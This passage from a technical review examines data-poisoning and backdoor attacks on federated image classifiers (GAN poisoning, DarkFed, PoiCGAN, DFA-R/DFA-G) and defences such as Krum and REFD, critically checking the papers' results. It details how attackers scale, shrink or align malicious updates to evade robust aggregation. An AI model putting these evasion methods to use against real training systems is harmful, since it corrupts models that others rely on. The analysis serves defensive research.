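Psychogyios, Velivassaki and colleagues (2023), in *GAN-Driven Data Poisoning Attacks and Their Mitigation in Federated Learning Systems*, describe an attack by Zhang and others that matches this design. They report that the experiments used CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing), and that the server used plain averaging with no defence. They add that the attacker may have to wait many rounds until the global model is good enough to serve as a discriminator, as in Hitaj's attack. By then the model has learned the victim class, and the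 attacker has to undo this.

### Dilution and scaling

A single client has little influence on an average. Suppose that ten clients have equal weight and that client $i$ changes the global model's weights by $u_i$. The server then calculates

$$w(t+1)=w(t)+\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}u_i$$

Suppose also that the attacker wants to raise one parameter by 0.5 while the nine honest clients leave it unchanged, as they roughly would late in training. Sending 0.5 would raise the parameter by only 0.05, so the attacker sends 5.0 to get the full increase. Multiplying the whole update by ten, a technique known as model replacement, does the same for every parameter. The new global model is then the attacker's model plus a tenth of the honest clients' combined changes.

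The update is now ten times as long, which a server can detect. Suppose all ten updates originally had length 1 and were perpendicular to one another. The squared distance between any two was $1^2+1^2=2$. After scaling, the squared distance between the attacker's update and an honest one is $10^2+1^2=101$. Multi-Krum, which keeps the updates closest to their neighbours, would discard the attacker's. Norm clipping, a simpler defence, shortens every update that exceeds a set length. A limit of 1 would return the attacker's update to its original length and a tenth of its intended effect.

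An attacker who cannot scale up its updates needs more clients. *DarkFed* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect for backdoors when the server uses norm clipping. Model replacement produced the chosen error 97.93% of the time when the attacker had 20% of the clients, but 0.53% of the time when it had 1%. For 3DFed, a newer attack, the rate fell from 98.71% to 0.52%. *DarkFed* notes that attackers in real industrial systems often make up 1% of the clients or less, whereas academic experiments commonly assume 20%. The later experiments described below give the attacker 20% to 40%.

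### Why the imitation has to be good

The attacker trains on generated images, but the error has to occur on real ones. If the model can distinguish the two, it can learn to label generated 5s as 6s and still classify real 5s correctly. The generators used to train substitute models, such as DaST's, did not have this problem, because their images only had to get useful outputs from the victim model. An untargeted attacker also has more freedom, because any drop in the model's accuracy serves the attacker's goal.

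A class representative is good enough for targeted poisoning, so Melis's objection that Hitaj's attack recovers only class representatives does not matter here. A poisoner who wants a model to misread stop signs doesn't need anyone's actual photograph of one. But if the class is varied, as "female" was in Melis's gender classifier, errors learned from a few typical images may not extend to all its members.

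A perfect imitation creates a different difficulty, because honest clients are training on equivalent images with the right label. Suppose the model cannot distinguish the real and generated images, and that a share $q$ of the training weight on them carries the label $t$. The cross-entropy is then

$$-q\log p_t-(1-q)\log p_v$$

which is lowest when $p_t=q$. With $q=0.3$, the model gives the wrong class a probability of 30% and still answers $v$. Federated averaging doesn't follow this rule exactly, since clients train separately and the attacker may scale the update. But the attacker is still pulling against every client that holds the victim class, so the attack should be easier when few of them do.

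### A test with missing digits

In *Temporal Analysis of Adversarial Attacks in Federated Learning*, Mapakshi, Akther and Stamp (2025) tested an attack much like the one by Zhang and colleagues, and found that it did surprisingly little damage. Each client had images of only seven of the ten MNIST digits, and a quarter of the clients were malicious. The malicious clients used a conditional GAN, which takes a class label as well as random noise, to generate the digits they lacked, and then labelled them as digits they had.

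The malicious clients attacked either in all ten training rounds, only in the middle 30% or only in the last 30%. For comparison, Mapakshi and colleagues ran a plain label-flipping attack, in which malicious clients changed the labels of their real images (0 became 1, 1 became 2, and so on). The table gives the global model's accuracy.

| Model | No attack | GAN, all rounds | GAN, last rounds | Plain flipping, all rounds | Plain flipping, last rounds |
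|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 94.49% | 91.73% | 91.18% | 88.05% | 75.56% |
| LSTM network | 97.20% | 96.04% | 96.39% | 96.56% | 96.62% |
| Logistic regression | 86.83% | 86.61% | 86.67% | 61.87% | 74.46% |
| Random forest | 77.70% | 55.11% | 61.05% | 72.40% | 65.73% |
| XGBoost | 85.25% | 83.25% | 62.51% | 79.75% | 74.02% |

The convolutional network lost less than three points when the GAN attack ran in every round, and logistic regression lost almost nothing. Plain flipping did more damage to both, although it needs no generator. The GAN attack seriously harmed random forests and XGBoost, which classify with collections of decision trees. The server adds every client's trees to the global model instead of averaging weights, so these results are not directly comparable with those for the neural networks.

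Mapakshi and colleagues class their attack as untargeted and report overall results rather than results for each digit. Overall accuracy can hide a targeted error, since a model that got one digit wrong every time would lose only about ten points. The convolutional network's accuracy fell by only 2.76 points, so even if the whole drop had come from a single digit, only about 28% of that digit's images would have changed from right to wrong. The attackers did not choose the images' labels to produce one particular error, which probably made the attack weaker than a targeted one.

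Filtering out unusual clients hardly helped against the GAN attack, except with XGBoost when the attack came in the last rounds. In most of the other cases, the attack did little damage.

### Attackers who pool real images

Other attackers start with real samples of the victim class, so they don't have to imitate unseen data. Psychogyios and colleagues assume that one attacker controls 30% of the clients and can combine their data. The model classifies photographs of grapevine leaves as healthy or as having one of three diseases. Every honest client has images of all four classes, and so do the malicious clients taken together.

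The attacker trains a single GAN on the pooled images and distributes its output to the malicious clients. To compensate for the small pool, the attacker trains the discriminator on randomly flipped, rotated, enlarged and shifted versions of each image. The attack can start in the first round because it doesn't need a well-trained global model. The malicious clients add the generated images to their original, correctly labelled ones and do not scale their updates.

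In the targeted version, the generator learns to produce only leaf blight images, and the attacker labels them "healthy". A vineyard that relied on the resulting model might leave diseased vines untreated. After 50 rounds, the model classified 58% of real blight images as healthy (56% according to the abstract), compared with 2.5% without the attack. Results for the other classes stayed about the same. Median, trimmed mean and Krum each lowered the figure only to about 51%. Psychogyios and colleagues think the attack was hard to filter out because the malicious clients also trained on clean data, which kept their updates close to the honest ones.

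In a second version, the generator learns all four classes and the attacker labels the generated images at random. This attack lowered overall accuracy by 25 to 30 points, and the three defences recovered only 5 to 7 of them. It has the same goal as untargeted GAN attacks such as VagueGAN, which Sun, Gao and colleagues (2024) describe in *A Model Consistency-Based Countermeasure to GAN-Based Data Poisoning Attack in Federated Learning*.

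The generated leaves were recognisable but imperfect. Their Fréchet inception distance, which measures how much a set of generated images differs from real ones, fell from nearly 500 early in training to about 160, which is still high. The attack evidently did not need a very close imitation. It may not have needed a generator at all, since Psychogyios and colleagues did not compare it with adding copies of the real blight images labelled "healthy". They generated new images because an attacker may be able to add to a client's data without being able to alter what is there, but such an attacker could also add copies.

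Psychogyios and colleagues propose a defence in which the server trains the global model for five more rounds on a clean dataset half the size of one client's. This stopped the model from classifying blight as healthy. After the random-label attack, it raised accuracy from 50% to 62%. That gain is less than half of the accuracy lost to the attack, although they write that the defence restored the accuracy of an unattacked model.

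### PoiCGAN

Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *PoiCGAN*, build the wrong label into the training of the generator. Their attacker also has real images of the victim class $s$ and wants the model to classify them as $t$. A normal conditional GAN learns to produce class $t$ when given the label $t$. In PoiCGAN, the attacker gives the discriminator real images of $s$ with the label $t$ and trains it to accept them as genuine:

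$$\mathcal{L}_D=-\mathbb{E}[\log D(x_i\mid y_i)]-\mathbb{E}[\log D(x_s\mid t)]-\mathbb{E}[\log(1-D(G(z\mid t)\mid t))],\qquad i\neq s$$

The first term covers real images of all the other classes with their correct labels, the second covers the relabelled victim class, and the third covers generated images, which the discriminator should reject. To fool this discriminator, the generator has to produce images resembling $s$ when given the label $t$, so its output already has the wrong label. However, the first term also includes real images of $t$ with the label $t$, which the discriminator learns to accept too. In theory the generator should then produce a mixture of the two classes, though Liu and colleagues describe its output as images of $s$.

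The experiments used three industrial datasets: power line defects, steel surface defects, and material textures. The server picked ten of the 20 clients per round, and 40% of the clients were malicious. From round 50 to round 200, the malicious clients trained only on poisoned data.

On average, the model made the chosen error on 83.97% of images of the victim class. According to the results, this success rate was between 15.57 and 30.8 points higher than those of the three earlier attacks. The abstract mistakenly describes it as "83.97% higher" than theirs. The model's overall accuracy was 85.13%, a drop of 8.87 points.

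Scaling the updates made the chosen error more common but reduced overall accuracy. Liu and colleagues got the best balance without scaling (a factor of 1). This fits how averaging dilutes updates. If four out of ten clients make the same change, the average already moves by 40% of it, and no update is unusually large.

Training the generator for longer helped only up to a point. In tests on the texture dataset, images from briefly trained generators had too few features of the victim class, so the model seldom made the chosen error on real images. The success rate rose with further training, reached 80% after 200 rounds, and then fell as the images came to look almost exactly like real ones. Liu and colleagues explain that the attack then becomes ordinary label flipping, which directly conflicts with what the model learns from the honest clients.

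PoiCGAN also held up better than the earlier attacks against defences:

| Dataset and defence | Earlier attacks | PoiCGAN |
|---|---|---|
| Power lines, FLAME | 8.7–13.0% | 56.5% |
| Steel surfaces, RLR | 25.0–55.0% | 70.0% |
| Textures, Krum | 10.0–25.0% | 75.0% |

FLAME groups similar updates, removes outliers and adds noise. RLR adjusts the learning rate when clients' updates look anomalous. Liu and colleagues tested each defence on a different dataset, so the table cannot show which defence works best. The percentages in the first row are multiples of 1/23 and the others are multiples of 1/20, which suggests that each rate comes from only about 20 test images. The advantage over the earlier attacks is mostly too large to be due to chance, even with so few images, but a 15-point gap on the steel images is a difference of only three images.

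These results provide little evidence about an attacker who has never seen the victim class, since the malicious clients in PoiCGAN have real images of it. These clients also know which aggregation rule and defences the server uses.

### Backdoors without imitation

When the error depends on a trigger, the poison may not have to resemble other clients' data. The attacker can choose any trigger and add it to the input later, so the model only has to learn to associate the trigger with a certain class.

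*Federated Learning Backdoor Attack Scheme Based on Generative Adversarial Network* (2021) presents Bac_GAN, an attack that uses a generator to embed the trigger in clean samples as a watermark. The altered samples then differ less from ordinary ones, so people are less likely to notice them. The attacker also scales the backdoored model so that the honest clients' updates do not cancel it out. The abstract reports that the attack is effective on MNIST and CIFAR-10 but gives no figures. The generator changes existing samples and does not have to reconstruct anyone else's data.

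Li and colleagues go further and do without task data altogether. In *DarkFed*, the attacker creates fake clients with software that imitates phones, until they make up about 20% of the total. These clients have no data for the task and cannot see the honest clients' updates. They do receive the global model, and they use a "shadow" dataset of unrelated images or even random noise. Starting from the global model $w$, they look for new weights $w'$ that minimise

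$$\sum_{x\in D_{sc}}\mathcal{L}\big(f_{w'}(x),f_w(x)\big)+\lambda\sum_{\tilde{x}\in D_{sp}}\mathcal{L}\big(f_{w'}(\tilde{x}),y_t\big)$$

Here $D_{sc}$ contains shadow images without the trigger, $D_{sp}$ contains shadow images with it, and $y_t$ is the attacker's chosen class. The first term keeps the model's outputs on unaltered images the same as before, and the second trains it to output $y_t$ when the trigger is present. The attacker doesn't need correct labels because the old model's outputs are used instead.

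Li and colleagues first tried this attack by fine-tuning a trained classifier, then moved to a federated system. GTSRB is a dataset of German traffic sign images.

| Shadow data | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Trigger success on CIFAR-10 | Trigger success on GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.17% | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| CIFAR-100 | 89.14% | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| GTSRB | 88.93% | 99.81% | 100.00% |
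| Gaussian noise, wide spread | 88.90% | 98.36% | 99.35% |
| Uniform noise | 89.06% | 93.19% | 97.99% |
| Gaussian noise, narrow spread | 89.02% | 79.63% | 83.54% |

A CIFAR-10 classifier learned the backdoor almost perfectly when the shadow data were pictures of traffic signs, and nearly as well when they were one kind of noise. Accuracy on ordinary images barely changed. The noise with the least variation gave the weakest result, so variety in the shadow data seems to matter more than resemblance to the task.

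Many defences would easily spot such updates in a federated system, so the attacker adds penalties to make them look more like honest ones. One penalty, $\|w'-w\|_2$, keeps the update small, so norm clipping removes less of it. Others are meant to stop the malicious updates from standing out as a group or being suspiciously similar to one another. Li and colleagues report that the full attack works about as well as the best attacks that use task data.

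*DarkFed* describes its attack as the first data-free backdoor attack on federated learning. *PoisonGAN* had already described a backdoor that uses generated imitations of other clients' data. DarkFed doesn't need to generate samples that belong to the task, so the generator in PoisonGAN's backdoor version seems unnecessary, at least for an ordinary trigger.

The same shortcut probably does not work for label flipping. To make a model misread ordinary stop signs, the attacker needs inputs that the model processes like stop signs, and random noise is unlikely to qualify. The shortcut probably also fails for "semantic" backdoors, whose trigger is a natural feature of the image. Li and colleagues describe one that makes a model classify all green cars as horses. An attacker with no pictures of green cars would have to find or generate some. A targeted attacker can thus avoid imitation by using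 an artificial trigger, but then someone has to add the trigger to every input that the model is meant to misclassify.

### Auditing clients with a GAN

A server can use a generator to defend against poisoning. *PDGAN* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2019) proposed this four months after the attack by Zhang and colleagues appeared, and the two papers share four authors. The server uses a GAN to reconstruct training data from the clients' updates, then tests each client's model on the generated data. If a model's accuracy is below a set threshold, the server treats the client as an attacker and leaves its update out of that round. Zhao and colleagues report that this worked on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Much the same group later published a journal version for networks of connected devices, *Detecting and mitigating poisoning attacks in federated learning using generative adversarial networks* (2022).

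This audit tests a model's predictions, whereas multi-Krum measures how far its weights are from those of the other models. The audit could catch an update of normal length that causes many errors. But a test of overall accuracy can easily miss a targeted error, especially as the threshold has to be low enough to accept honest clients with unusual data. Checking each class separately would make label flipping easier to detect. A backdoor would probably pass either test, because the generated images do not contain the trigger.

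The audit also reduces privacy. The server needs access to each client's individual update, which rules out ordinary secure aggregation, and it has to reconstruct the kind of data that federated learning is meant to keep on the clients' devices.

Zafar, Teixeira and Toor (2025) return to the idea in *Robust Federated Learning Against Poisoning Attacks*, using a conditional GAN so that the server can generate test images of any class it chooses. They describe the method as privacy-preserving. It needs no outside dataset and no estimate of how many clients are malicious. By comparison, the repair proposed by Psychogyios and colleagues requires clean images at the server, and trimmed mean works best when the server knows roughly how many attackers to expect.

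## Untargeted federated poisoning without any data

An attacker who only wants to ruin a federated model can use any images that make it worse, without having to imitate any class. Huang and colleagues designed two data-free attacks (DFAs) for this purpose, DFA-R and DFA-G. In both, the attacker uses the global model to make synthetic images, trains on them with a false label and sends the resulting weights to the server.

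### What the attacker has to work with

The setting is a cross-device system that anyone can join. The attacker adds new clients rather than taking over existing ones. Encryption hides the honest clients' updates, and the attacker does not know which defence the server uses. A single party does all the computing and passes the result to the malicious clients, which may all send the same update. Malicious clients can make up at most half of all clients.

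The attacker starts without any images and has only the current global model, $w(t)$, to work from.

The simplest attack would be to send random weights, but servers can easily filter these out. When Huang and colleagues tried it, multi-Krum accepted only 2.62% of such updates on Fashion-MNIST and 6.57% on CIFAR-10, while Bulyan accepted 3.27% on Fashion-MNIST and none on CIFAR-10. A successful update has to do harm while staying close to the global model, so the attacker starts from $w(t)$ and trains it on harmful images.

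### DFA-R: images that fit no class

DFA-R starts with an image $A$ made of random pixels. A filter layer, which is a single convolutional layer with weights $\phi$, turns it into an image $f_\phi(A)$ of the same size as the real ones. The filter is in effect a very small generator. The attacker passes the image to the global model and adjusts the filter until the model spreads its prediction as evenly as possible over all $L$ classes:

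$$\min_{\phi}\;-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{c=1}^{L}\log p_c\big(f_\phi(A)\big)$$

Here $p_c$ is the probability that the global model gives to class $c$. The random image and the global model stay fixed during this step. With ten classes, the loss has its minimum of about 2.30 when every class gets a probability of 0.1. If one class got 0.91 and the others 0.01 each, the loss would be about 4.15.

The attacker repeats this for each image (the main experiments used 50), gives them all the same randomly chosen label $\tilde{y}$, and trains a copy of the global model on them. Huang and colleagues say that such images are bound to confuse the model. A likely reason is that an ambiguous image lies close to the boundaries between classes, so a small change in the weights is enough to move it into class $\tilde{y}$. The same change may also move real images near those boundaries into that class.

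### DFA-G: images unlike one class

DFA-G trains a small generator network $G_\theta$ that turns random noise $Z$ into images. The attacker chooses a class $\tilde{y}$ at random and keeps it for the whole attack. With the global model fixed, the generator learns to produce images that the model does not assign to that class:

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_Z\big[-\log p_{\tilde{y}}(G_\theta(Z))\big]$$

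The attacker then labels the images $\tilde{y}$ anyway and trains the model's weights $w$ on them:

$$\min_w\;\mathbb{E}_Z\big[-\log p_{\tilde{y}}(G_\theta(Z))\big]+\mathcal{L}_d$$

The two steps use the same loss, apart from the added term $\mathcal{L}_d$, which is meant to hide the update. The generator raises this loss as far as it can, and training the classifier then lowers it. If the generator has reduced $p_{\tilde{y}}$ to 0.001, each image starts the second step with a loss of 6.9, compared with 2.30 for a perfectly ambiguous DFA-R image.

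Huang and colleagues describe this as label flipping in which the attacker also creates the data. The attacker uses the global model's own classification in place of a correct label, then assigns a different label, $\tilde{y}$. The image can look like static, as long as the model gives $\tilde{y}$ a very low probability.

### Keeping the update small

The added term, which both attacks use, is

$$\mathcal{L}_d=\|w-w(t)\|_2-\|w(t)-w(t-1)\|_2$$

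The first part is the distance between the malicious model and the current global model, and the second is the distance the global model moved in the previous round. Huang and colleagues write that the term guides training so that the malicious update differs from the global model by about as much as in previous rounds.

The formula does not do this. Its second part contains only past models, so it is constant while the attacker trains $w$. Its gradient is therefore zero, and removing it would not change the training. This leaves a plain penalty on distance from the global model, which the DarkFed backdoor also uses. For example, if the global model moved by 2.0 in the previous round, a malicious update of length 3.0 gives $\mathcal{L}_d=1.0$, one of length 2.0 gives 0, and one of length 0.5 gives −1.5. The term keeps falling as the update gets shorter, even when the update is already much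 shorter than the previous step.

A simplified example shows why a short update has an advantage against multi-Krum. Suppose a round has eight honest updates of length 1, all perpendicular to one another, and two identical malicious updates perpendicular to all the honest ones. Multi-Krum scores each update by its average squared distance to the eight nearest updates, itself included, and discards the updates with the highest scores. If the malicious updates also have length 1, the squared distance between any two different updates is 2. An honest update scores $(0+7\times2)/8=1.75$. A malicious one scores $(0+0+6\times2)/8=1.5$, because the other malicious update is at distance zero. The server would therefore discard honest updates first. Halving the length of the malicious updates lowers their score to 0.94, while doubling it raises their score to 3.75, and the server would discard them.

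The identical updates, which Huang and colleagues assume for simplicity, therefore also help the attack. A defence that looks for suspiciously similar clients might detect the attack, but Huang and colleagues cite earlier work in which attackers evaded such defences by adding a little noise.

They tested both attacks on Fashion-MNIST with and without the distance term. The term helped in all eight combinations of attack and defence, though often only slightly. The largest effects were on DFA-R. With multi-Krum, the share of malicious updates that passed rose from 41.92% to 70.33%, and the relative loss of accuracy rose from 17.68% to 35.85%. With median aggregation, the loss rose only from 23.72% to 24.39%.

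### Three better-informed attacks

Huang and colleagues compared DFA with three attacks that rely on the honest clients' updates or on real data.

LIE (from the title *A Little Is Enough*) calculates the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the honest updates for each parameter, then submits a value shifted from the mean by a small multiple of the deviation, such as $\mu+z\sigma$. The small shift keeps the value within the normal spread of honest values, so it usually passes the defence but does limited damage.

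The Fang attack pushes the model's parameters in the opposite direction to the honest updates. In the original version, the attacker uses knowledge of the server's defence to decide how far to push. Huang and colleagues used the version built for trimmed mean and median, the only one with published code, against all four defences. Its poor results against multi-Krum and Bulyan are therefore weak evidence of how the attack would perform if the attacker knew that the server used one of those rules.

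Min-Max also starts from the honest mean, but chooses the size of the shift anew in each round. With $\mu$ as the mean of the honest updates $u_i$, $p$ as the direction of the shift and $\gamma$ as its size, it looks for the largest $\gamma$ that satisfies

$$\max_i\|\mu+\gamma p-u_i\|\;\le\;\max_{i,j}\|u_i-u_j\|$$

Min-Max keeps the malicious update no further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other. It requires no knowledge of the defence, so it is the fairest comparison for DFA. However, it uses much more information, because it requires access to the honest updates and DFA does not.

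### The experiments

The simulated system had 100 clients, 20 of them malicious. In each round the server picked ten clients at random, and each trained for one pass over its data. The datasets, each with ten classes, were Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, which consists of photographed house-number digits. Huang and colleagues used only a tenth of the training images for Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, which left about 60 and 50 images per client, respectively, and split the data with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5. The classifiers were small convolutional networks. Every result is the average of three runs.

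With random selection, the number of malicious clients varies from round to round. It averages two but is below two in about 36% of rounds and three or more in about 32%. Bulyan's theoretical guarantee assumes at most one malicious client in ten, and about 64% of rounds had more. The results for Bulyan therefore do not contradict the guarantee.

The main measure is the "attack success rate",

$$\text{ASR}=\frac{\text{acc}-\text{acc}_m}{\text{acc}}$$

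where $\text{acc}$ is the accuracy with neither an attack nor a defence, and $\text{acc}_m$ is the highest accuracy that the attacked model reached at any point in the run. Despite its name, the rate is a relative loss of accuracy. It is 35.85% when accuracy falls from 82% to 52.6%. Taking the highest accuracy favours the defender, since a model that briefly did well and then collapsed would still count as fairly accurate.

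Without an attack or a defence, accuracy was 82% on Fashion-MNIST, 50% on CIFAR-10 and 86% on SVHN. The table gives the relative loss under each attack.

| Dataset | Defence | Fang | LIE | Min-Max | DFA-R | DFA-G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Multi-Krum | 10.37% | 11.34% | 17.93% | 35.85% | 21.59% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Bulyan | 16.91% | 8.54% | 30.73% | 13.66% | 27.07% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Trimmed mean | 62.32% | 26.95% | 53.90% | 73.29% | 37.44% |
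| Fashion-MNIST | Median | 25.49% | 10.49% | 24.39% | 24.39% | 25.73% |
| CIFAR-10 | Multi-Krum | 31.80% | 33.00% | 44.40% | 50.80% | 51.20% |
| CIFAR-10 | Bulyan | 43.30% | 37.20% | 57.60% | 55.60% | 56.60% |
| CIFAR-10 | Trimmed mean | 72.20% | 73.80% | 74.80% | 71.20% | 75.00% |
| CIFAR-10 | Median | 51.00% | 26.00% | 50.20% | 50.60% | 52.40% |
| SVHN | Multi-Krum | 4.83% | 5.97% | 67.41% | 29.85% | 69.35% |
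| SVHN | Bulyan | 15.08% | 41.65% | 77.14% | 77.56% | 50.35% |
| SVHN | Trimmed mean | 77.22% | 45.63% | 50.53% | 51.09% | 52.17% |
| SVHN | Median | 30.62% | 2.76% | 49.56% | 20.84% | 24.31% |

Huang and colleagues conclude that their attacks do about as well as the better-informed ones, and slightly better in most cases. The better of the two DFA variants in each row beats Min-Max in nine of the twelve rows, but an attacker who doesn't know the defence cannot tell which variant to choose. DFA-R alone beats Min-Max in six rows, loses in five and ties in one, while DFA-G wins in seven and loses in five. Averaged over all rows, the loss is 49.9% for Min-Max, 46.2% for DFA-R and 45.3% for DFA-G.

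Many of the wins are also tiny. DFA-R's lead over Min-Max with Bulyan on SVHN is 0.42 points, and the published table gives no measure of variation between the three runs. The clearest differences are in both directions. DFA-R does twice as much damage as Min-Max with multi-Krum on Fashion-MNIST, while Min-Max does twice as much as DFA-G with median on SVHN. The table seems to support "similar to Min-Max" but not "slightly better". This is still a strong result for an attacker who sees none of the other updates.

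DFA-R does more damage than DFA-G when the server accepts its updates, but a strict server usually rejects them. On Fashion-MNIST, 70.33% of DFA-R's updates got past multi-Krum but only 6.86% got past Bulyan, compared with 89.02% and 69.33% for DFA-G. DFA-R optimises every image separately from fresh random pixels, so its images probably vary more and move the weights further.

DFA-G's updates passed multi-Krum 89% of the time. The rule probably kept eight of the ten updates, which would give a randomly chosen update an 80% chance of passing. If so, DFA-G's updates were more likely to pass than honest ones, and about nine in ten of the discarded updates came from honest clients.

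The abstract claims that the attacks evade all the defences in at least half of cases on CIFAR-10. The pass rates support this for multi-Krum and Bulyan. Median and trimmed mean do not accept or reject whole updates, so they have no pass rate.

### How many malicious clients, and how different the data

Huang and colleagues also varied the share of malicious clients between 10% and 30%. More attackers did more damage, and DFA-R usually did the most, although Min-Max did more against multi-Krum when 10% of clients were malicious. These tests used Fashion-MNIST with multi-Krum and trimmed mean, the two defences against which DFA-R had the largest lead in the main results, so they give a favourable picture of it.

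The DFA experiments did not include attacker shares below 10%, because earlier work had found them ineffective. At the 1% that *DarkFed* describes as more realistic, a system of 100 clients would have one attacker, and the server would pick it in only one round in ten. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026), a review of federated learning, cites a study finding that poisoning with wrong labels can be largely ineffective because averaging dilutes it. DFA also poisons with wrong labels, so the same objection applies unless attackers can easily create fake clients.

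As expected, heterogeneous data generally made all the attacks stronger. Huang and colleagues tested this mainly with Bulyan. Min-Max did best in most cases, though DFA-R led on CIFAR-10 when the data differed most, at a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1. One exception to the trend was DFA-G on SVHN, where its success rate was 50.35% at a parameter of 0.5 but 71.68% at 0.9, where clients' data are more alike. Each setting was run three times, so this may be chance.

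### What the defence costs by itself

A robust aggregation rule can lower accuracy even when every client is honest, because it throws away useful updates. The attack success rate ignores this, since it compares an attacked model that has a defence with an unattacked model that has none. If $\text{acc}_d$ is the accuracy with the defence but no attack, the drop in accuracy has two parts:

$$\text{acc}-\text{acc}_m=(\text{acc}-\text{acc}_d)+(\text{acc}_d-\text{acc}_m)$$

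The defence causes the first part, and the attack causes only the second. Huang and colleagues count both as the attack's success and do not report $\text{acc}_d$. They concede that median has low accuracy on CIFAR-10 with heterogeneous data even without an attack, and that the choice of attack therefore matters less there.

The paper's figures give a rough idea of how large the problem is. With median on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 23.8% under DFA-G and 37.0% under LIE. LIE is unlikely to have improved the model, so median without an attack probably reaches at least 37%. At exactly 37%, the defence accounts for 13 of the 26.2 points lost, and DFA-G's relative effect falls from 52.4% to 35.7%. If median scores higher than 37% without an attack, the attack accounts for more of the loss.

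The results for trimmed mean on CIFAR-10 are harder to interpret. Under all five attacks, accuracy peaked at between 12.5% and 14.4% during training, where guessing would give 10%. Yet Huang and colleagues report that DFA is relatively weak in the first rounds, when the global model is not yet good enough to guide it, so the model should have learned something before the attack became effective. Trimmed mean may have worked badly in this system even without an attack.

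*Heterogeneity-Oblivious Robust Federated Learning* (2025) tested LIE, Min-Max and Fang on the same dataset, also at a heterogeneity setting of 0.5. With trimmed mean, accuracy stayed between 37.8% and 40.1%. The gap adds to the doubt about the earlier experiment but does not prove it was flawed, since other conditions may have differed.

SVHN has a similar problem. The most common digit makes up about 19.6% of its test images, so a model that always predicted it would reach that accuracy. Three attacked models scored almost exactly this: Fang with trimmed mean (19.59%), Min-Max with Bulyan (19.66%) and DFA-R with Bulyan (19.30%). Those models apparently learned nothing at any stage. Under the other attacks, models using the same two defences reached 41% to 73%, so the defences did not always cause this failure by themselves, but a run without an attack would show how much they contributed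 to it.

Later papers have included runs with a defence but no attack. In *Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?* (2025), trimmed mean on Fashion-MNIST had an error rate of 0.21 without an attack and 0.47 under the Trim attack. Both figures include the defence, so the whole increase comes from the attack. *FL-OA* (2026) reports that, on CIFAR-10 with no attackers, Krum reached 80.94% accuracy when clients had similar data and 74.75% when their data differed strongly. The paper's own defence scored about five points higher in both cases, at 85.75% and 79.45%. A loss of accuracy of that size would change the details of the DFA results but not the overall finding that the attacks do harm.

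### Does the generator need training?

To test whether the global model's feedback helps, Huang and colleagues left the filter and the generator at their random starting values. The attacker still labelled the resulting images $\tilde{y}$ and trained on them. The table again gives the relative loss of accuracy.

| Dataset and defence | DFA-R, untrained | DFA-R, trained | DFA-G, untrained | DFA-G, trained |
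|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, multi-Krum | 18.17% | 35.85% | 17.07% | 21.59% |
| Fashion-MNIST, Bulyan | 23.66% | 13.66% | 24.88% | 27.07% |
| Fashion-MNIST, trimmed mean | 37.20% | 73.29% | 30.73% | 37.44% |
| Fashion-MNIST, median | 21.22% | 24.39% | 22.44% | 25.73% |
| CIFAR-10, multi-Krum | 50.00% | 50.80% | 38.60% | 51.20% |
| CIFAR-10, Bulyan | 56.00% | 55.65% | 47.80% | 56.60% |
| CIFAR-10, trimmed mean | 71.14% | 71.20% | 71.40% | 75.00% |
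| CIFAR-10, median | 48.60% | 50.60% | 50.60% | 52.40% |

Their figures for DFA-R on CIFAR-10 contradict their conclusion that training is necessary. Training the filter added 2 points with median, less than one with multi-Krum and almost nothing with trimmed mean, and it subtracted a third of a point with Bulyan. An untrained filter only turns one random pattern into another, so the attacker could do nearly the same damage by training on noise with a single label.

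Training mattered more on Fashion-MNIST, where it roughly doubled DFA-R's effect with multi-Krum and trimmed mean. It backfired with Bulyan, which accepted 57.50% of the untrained version's updates but only 6.86% of the trained version's, because training made the updates more conspicuous as well as more harmful. Training improved DFA-G in all eight cases, mostly by a few points. The largest gains were on CIFAR-10 with multi-Krum and Bulyan, where training also raised the pass rate, from 56.46% to 88.14% with multi-Krum and from 37.35% to 63.99% with Bulyan.

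The global model's feedback thus helps a lot in some settings and hardly at all in others. Where it does not help, most of the attack's effect must come from the label, the shared starting point and the penalty on distance. Other attackers do not use a generator, and Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues note that fake clients sending poisoned updates can significantly reduce accuracy even against classical defences.

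In another test, the attacker used real images instead of synthetic ones, gave them all the label $\tilde{y}$ and trained with the same distance term. Huang and colleagues found that the synthetic images did more damage, and argue that even an attacker who has data may do better without it. But the test covers only one way of using real data. Some of the real images belong to class $\tilde{y}$, so their labels are correct and may even help the model. An attacker with real data could also simulate honest updates and use them in a stronger attack, such as Min-Max.

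### REFD, a defence that looks at predictions

Multi-Krum and Bulyan compare weights, and DFA's updates often look normal by that standard. Huang and colleagues therefore designed a defence, REFD, that examines what each client's model predicts. The server needs a reference set $D_r$ of real images with an equal number from each class. It runs every submitted model on these images and calculates two values.

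The balance value looks for a model that favours certain classes. If $A_i$ is the list of how many images client $i$'s model assigns to each class, then

$$B_i=\frac{1}{\text{std}(A_i)}$$

or 1 if the standard deviation is zero. The confidence value is the model's average probability for its own top answer:

$$V_i=\frac{1}{|D_r|}\sum_{j=1}^{|D_r|}\max_c\,p_c(x_j)$$

The server combines the two into a score. With equal weight on each, it is

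$$D_i=\frac{2B_iV_i}{B_i+V_i}$$

The server leaves out the clients with the lowest scores, two per round in the experiments. Huang and colleagues intended the balance value to catch DFA-G, whose updates favour the class $\tilde{y}$, and the confidence value to catch DFA-R, whose images lead to low-confidence predictions.

### Why confidence hardly counts

The two values are on very different scales. Suppose that the reference set has 1,000 images in ten classes, and that a model assigns all of them to one class. The counts are 1,000 once and 0 nine times, with a mean of 100, so the standard deviation is

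$$\sqrt{\frac{900^2+9\times100^2}{10}}=300$$

The balance value is then 1/300, or about 0.0033. The confidence value can never fall below 0.1, because the highest of ten probabilities that add up to one is at least that. When $B$ is much smaller than $V$, the score is close to $2B$ and $V$ nearly drops out. Four imaginary models illustrate the effect:

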